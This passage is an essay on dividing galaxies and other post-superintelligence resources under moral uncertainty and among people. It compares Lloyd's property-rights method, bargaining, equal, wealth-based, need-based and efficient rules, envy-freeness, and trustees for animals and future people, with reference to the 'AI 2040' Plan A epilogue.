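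Lloyd's own proposal treats each theory as an owner. The cosmopolitan owner starts with $60,000 and the parochial one with $40,000, and each can spend its money or trade with the other. Here they have nothing to trade, so the split stays at 60–40. Trade matters more when a person has several things to divide. Lloyd imagines Kathleen, who is deciding how to use her working life and her money. One of her theories says the world most needs her climate research, and the other says it most needs her donations to global health. After the two owners trade, she might spend more hours on climate research and give all her money to global health.

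People may favor a proportional split only out of bad habit. Lloyd notes that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four fifths into stocks. He replies that his intuition about divided moral beliefs survives reflection much better than any similar intuition about investments, but this will persuade only people who share his intuition.

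So far, neither cause has had enough money. The results change if Rosa is dividing the cosmic endowment and her parochial values are satiable. The table's third column assumes that a hundred-thousandth of all resources half satisfies the parochial values, as in the earlier formula, and that the cosmopolitan values remain linear. Each split lists the cosmopolitan share first.

| Method | Both linear | Parochial satiable | What it assumes |
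| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favoured theory | 100–0 | 100–0 | Only the theory she believes most should count. |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 100–0 | 99.7–0.3 | The theories share a scale, and complete success is equally important on each. |
| Bargaining | 60–40, or about 50–50 if the cosmopolitan theory is risk-averse | 99.8–0.2 | A lottery follows if talks fail, and each theory treats risk in the standard way. |
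| Parliament with majority rule | 100–0 | 100–0 | Delegates make no deals. |
| Parliament with a random ballot | 60–40 | Between 60–40 and almost 100–0 | Delegates make deals to avoid the lottery. |
| Property rights | 60–40 | 60–40, unless the owners trade | Confidence in a theory entitles it to resources. |

With satiable values, expected choiceworthiness and bargaining give almost the same answer, and both leave the parochial side more than 99% satisfied. Lloyd's method leaves the cosmopolitan side with only 60%, while the parochial side keeps resources it hardly needs. The two sides could improve on this by trading if the parochial side wanted something in return, such as a guarantee about Earth.

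Rosa could be much less than 40% confident in parochial values and still leave Earth alone. At 1% confidence, maximising expected choiceworthiness would set aside about 0.03% of everything for those values, enough to leave them 97% satisfied. Lloyd's method would set aside 1%, or 200 million galaxies. But the 0.03% figure assumes that complete success is equally important on both theories, which an expansionist could reject. If she measured everything in lives, the 10²⁶ lives that one star might support would easily outweigh a 1% chance that Earth's traditions matter in their own right.

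### Four rules for dividing among people

Rosa can rely on her own confidence, but a population has no single set of beliefs to rely on. One alternative is to give everyone an equal share, so that nobody has to judge anyone else's values. With 20 billion galaxies and 8 billion people, each person would get two and a half galaxies. But this rule leaves out people born later, and including them would reward whoever multiplies fastest. A commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* warns that people could clone themselves to claim more. The post's author suggests counting all of a person's clones as one claimant.

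Dividing by existing wealth would produce very different shares. If the world's assets are worth about $500 trillion and people exchanged all of them for galaxies, each galaxy would cost $25,000. Someone with $100 billion would get four million galaxies, and someone with nothing would get none. A practical advantage of this plan is that the rich would have less reason to obstruct it. People usually defend inequality by saying that it rewards work and talent or helps markets function. Another comment on the same post argues that neither defence would hold after superintelligence, and in any case nobody's work made the galaxies.

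A rule based on need would use very little of the available resources. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, 1% of it could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. At one doubling every six months, the 16 doublings would take eight years. The rule could end poverty and still leave nearly every galaxy unassigned, unless a much longer life also counts as a need.

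An efficient division would give resources to whoever can produce the most value with them. The expansionists and the traditionalists can't agree on how to apply this rule because they disagree about what is valuable. By the expansionists' measure, the expansionists should get everything. A more neutral version would add up how fully each side achieves its own ideal. With the satiable values in the table, this total is highest when the parochial side gets about 0.3% of the resources, which leaves both sides 99.7% satisfied. But this version can't settle a dispute between two groups of expansionists with different ideals, since the total stays the same however they divide the resources.

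### The dispute over "AI 2040"

A plan can start with one of these rules and end with another. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the scenario at the centre of *AI 2040*, covers who gets the galaxies in an epilogue and a "Space Governance Plan". *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the team kept this material out of the main text because they worried that policymakers would find galaxy auctions weird.

As the *Contra* post describes it, the epilogue distributes claims to space broadly, but rich people can buy the claims with assets on Earth, so present wealth still influences who owns the galaxies. The supplement suggests a waiting period before anyone can sell. It also raises the option of distributing 10% of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. The epilogue would reserve another 10% for people who had behaved altruistically, but according to the post, this probably wouldn't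 change behaviour much, because people afraid of permanent poverty would concentrate on getting rich.

If people could sell their galaxies freely, the traditionalists could trade theirs for guarantees about Earth, but the critic worries that people would sell too cheaply. After the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them for very little, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. People selling galaxies would know even less about what they were giving up. At $25,000 per galaxy, no small group could afford most of them, so the danger depends on prices falling far below that, which might happen if billions of people wanted to sell at once.

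The post defends its proposed ban on sales by pointing out that people already can't sell their organs, most US pension rights or themselves. The comparison is convincing for people who would use a galaxy to live longer, but less so for traditionalists who wouldn't.

The post also argues that the prospect of permanent ownership creates bad incentives now, because people who expect their wealth on a certain date to fix their share forever will take reckless bets and oppose safety measures that might delay their profits. The supplement similarly warns that people who expect bargaining power to determine their share will compete for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. Bad incentives seem the most serious objection to dividing by wealth, because the objection applies even to people who don't mind inequality.

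One way to weaken the incentive is to leave most of the endowment unallocated. The post proposes distributing only the resources within 1,000 light years now and deciding on each further shell of the same thickness later. Reaching the edge, 16.5 billion light years away, would take 16.5 million rounds, which leaves plenty of time to correct mistakes. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* likewise recommends delaying decisions about space governance to keep options open. But delay helps less if early winners can control the later rounds. A commenter on the post argues that "property is power", since the rich can pay to get favourable laws passed.

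Existing law doesn't settle who would own the galaxies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits countries from claiming sovereignty over other planets. Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, which argues for keeping space as a commons, describes a dispute over whether the treaty also bans private ownership and whether it covers materials already removed. On 3 November 2026, President Trump proclaimed that American citizens have a right to settle the solar system under US law. *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (2026) reports that the proclamation created no new programme or funding. If governments accept such claims, later negotiators may have to start from whatever the first settlers hold.

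Wealth might also stop mattering. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* lists reasons to doubt that present inequality would last, including that AI might kill everyone and that benevolent superintelligences might equalize people's wealth.

### Whether 99 to 1 is fair

Suppose the expansionists get 99% of the stars, the traditionalists get 1%, including Earth, and each side is at least 99% satisfied. The traditionalists wouldn't swap their share for all the other galaxies, and the expansionists wouldn't swap either. Economists call a division like this, in which nobody prefers someone else's share, envy-free. Neither side has an obvious complaint, even though one has 99 times as much as the other.

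Satisfaction can be a misleading measure, though. People who have never had much may have learned to want little, or may not know what they are missing. Equalising satisfaction also favours people whose ambitions take more resources to satisfy. If one group is content with a planet and another wants its founder's statue in every galaxy, the statue builders would get nearly everything. Dworkin called such ambitions expensive tastes and argued that they don't entitle anyone to extra resources. He thought people should start with equal resources and then be free to trade.

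By that standard, the fairness of a 99 to 1 split depends on how it came about. If the traditionalists began with half of the galaxies and sold most of them at a good price, they have no complaint. If the expansionists took 99% on the grounds that the traditionalists wouldn't miss it, they owe compensation, because the traditionalists could have traded those galaxies for better medicine or stronger guarantees about Earth.

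If the traditionalists' descendants want more than the traditionalists do, 1% of the endowment leaves far more room for that than Earth alone would. But the share's security may matter more than its size. A group that keeps its 1% only while its neighbours remain friendly has a much worse deal than its present satisfaction suggests, and a slightly larger share wouldn't help it much.

### Those who cannot bargain

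A division can be envy-free for both sides and still be terrible for the hens on the traditionalists' farms. The easiest way to protect beings who can't negotiate is to settle some rights before bargaining starts. The *AI 2040* epilogue includes a set of universal rights, which its critic strongly supports. But the supplement's guardian AI, as Forethought quotes it, would enforce property rights, which don't protect animals because they own no property.

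Another option is to give animals a trustee at the negotiations. Wales has a similar office for people not yet born, a Future Generations Commissioner who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but can't overrule them. A trustee for the hens would need more power. The choice would also be contentious, because a trustee chosen by the traditionalists might accept the farms, while one chosen by the suffering-preventers might want to close them all. Limiting the trustee to interests that people can observe, such as avoiding pain, would narrow the disagreement.

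Animals' interests could also count because people are unsure how much animals matter. If Rosa were 10% confident that a hen's pain matters as much as her own, Lloyd's method would give that view a tenth of her resources. Hens can't use galaxies, but the share's imaginary owner could trade it for a promise to treat them better. The method gives animals only as much weight as humans think they might deserve, and it would give digital minds nothing if nobody believed they could feel anything.

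Beings who don't yet exist are harder to represent. Some people will live on Earth in 300 years under almost any agreement, and a trustee could reasonably ask for a habitable planet on their behalf. But the division determines whether anyone will ever live in a distant galaxy. A trustee for all the happy people who might live there would always side with the expansionists, and if each possible person had a vote, the possible inhabitants of a single star system would outnumber everyone on Earth. Appointing such a trustee would decide the main dispute in the expansionists' favour before the talks began.

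Reserving part of the endowment avoids this problem. Whoever exists in a thousand years could claim a share then, and nobody today would have to choose them. But the groups that had multiplied fastest by then would have the most claimants, so the reserve would need a cap on each group's share.
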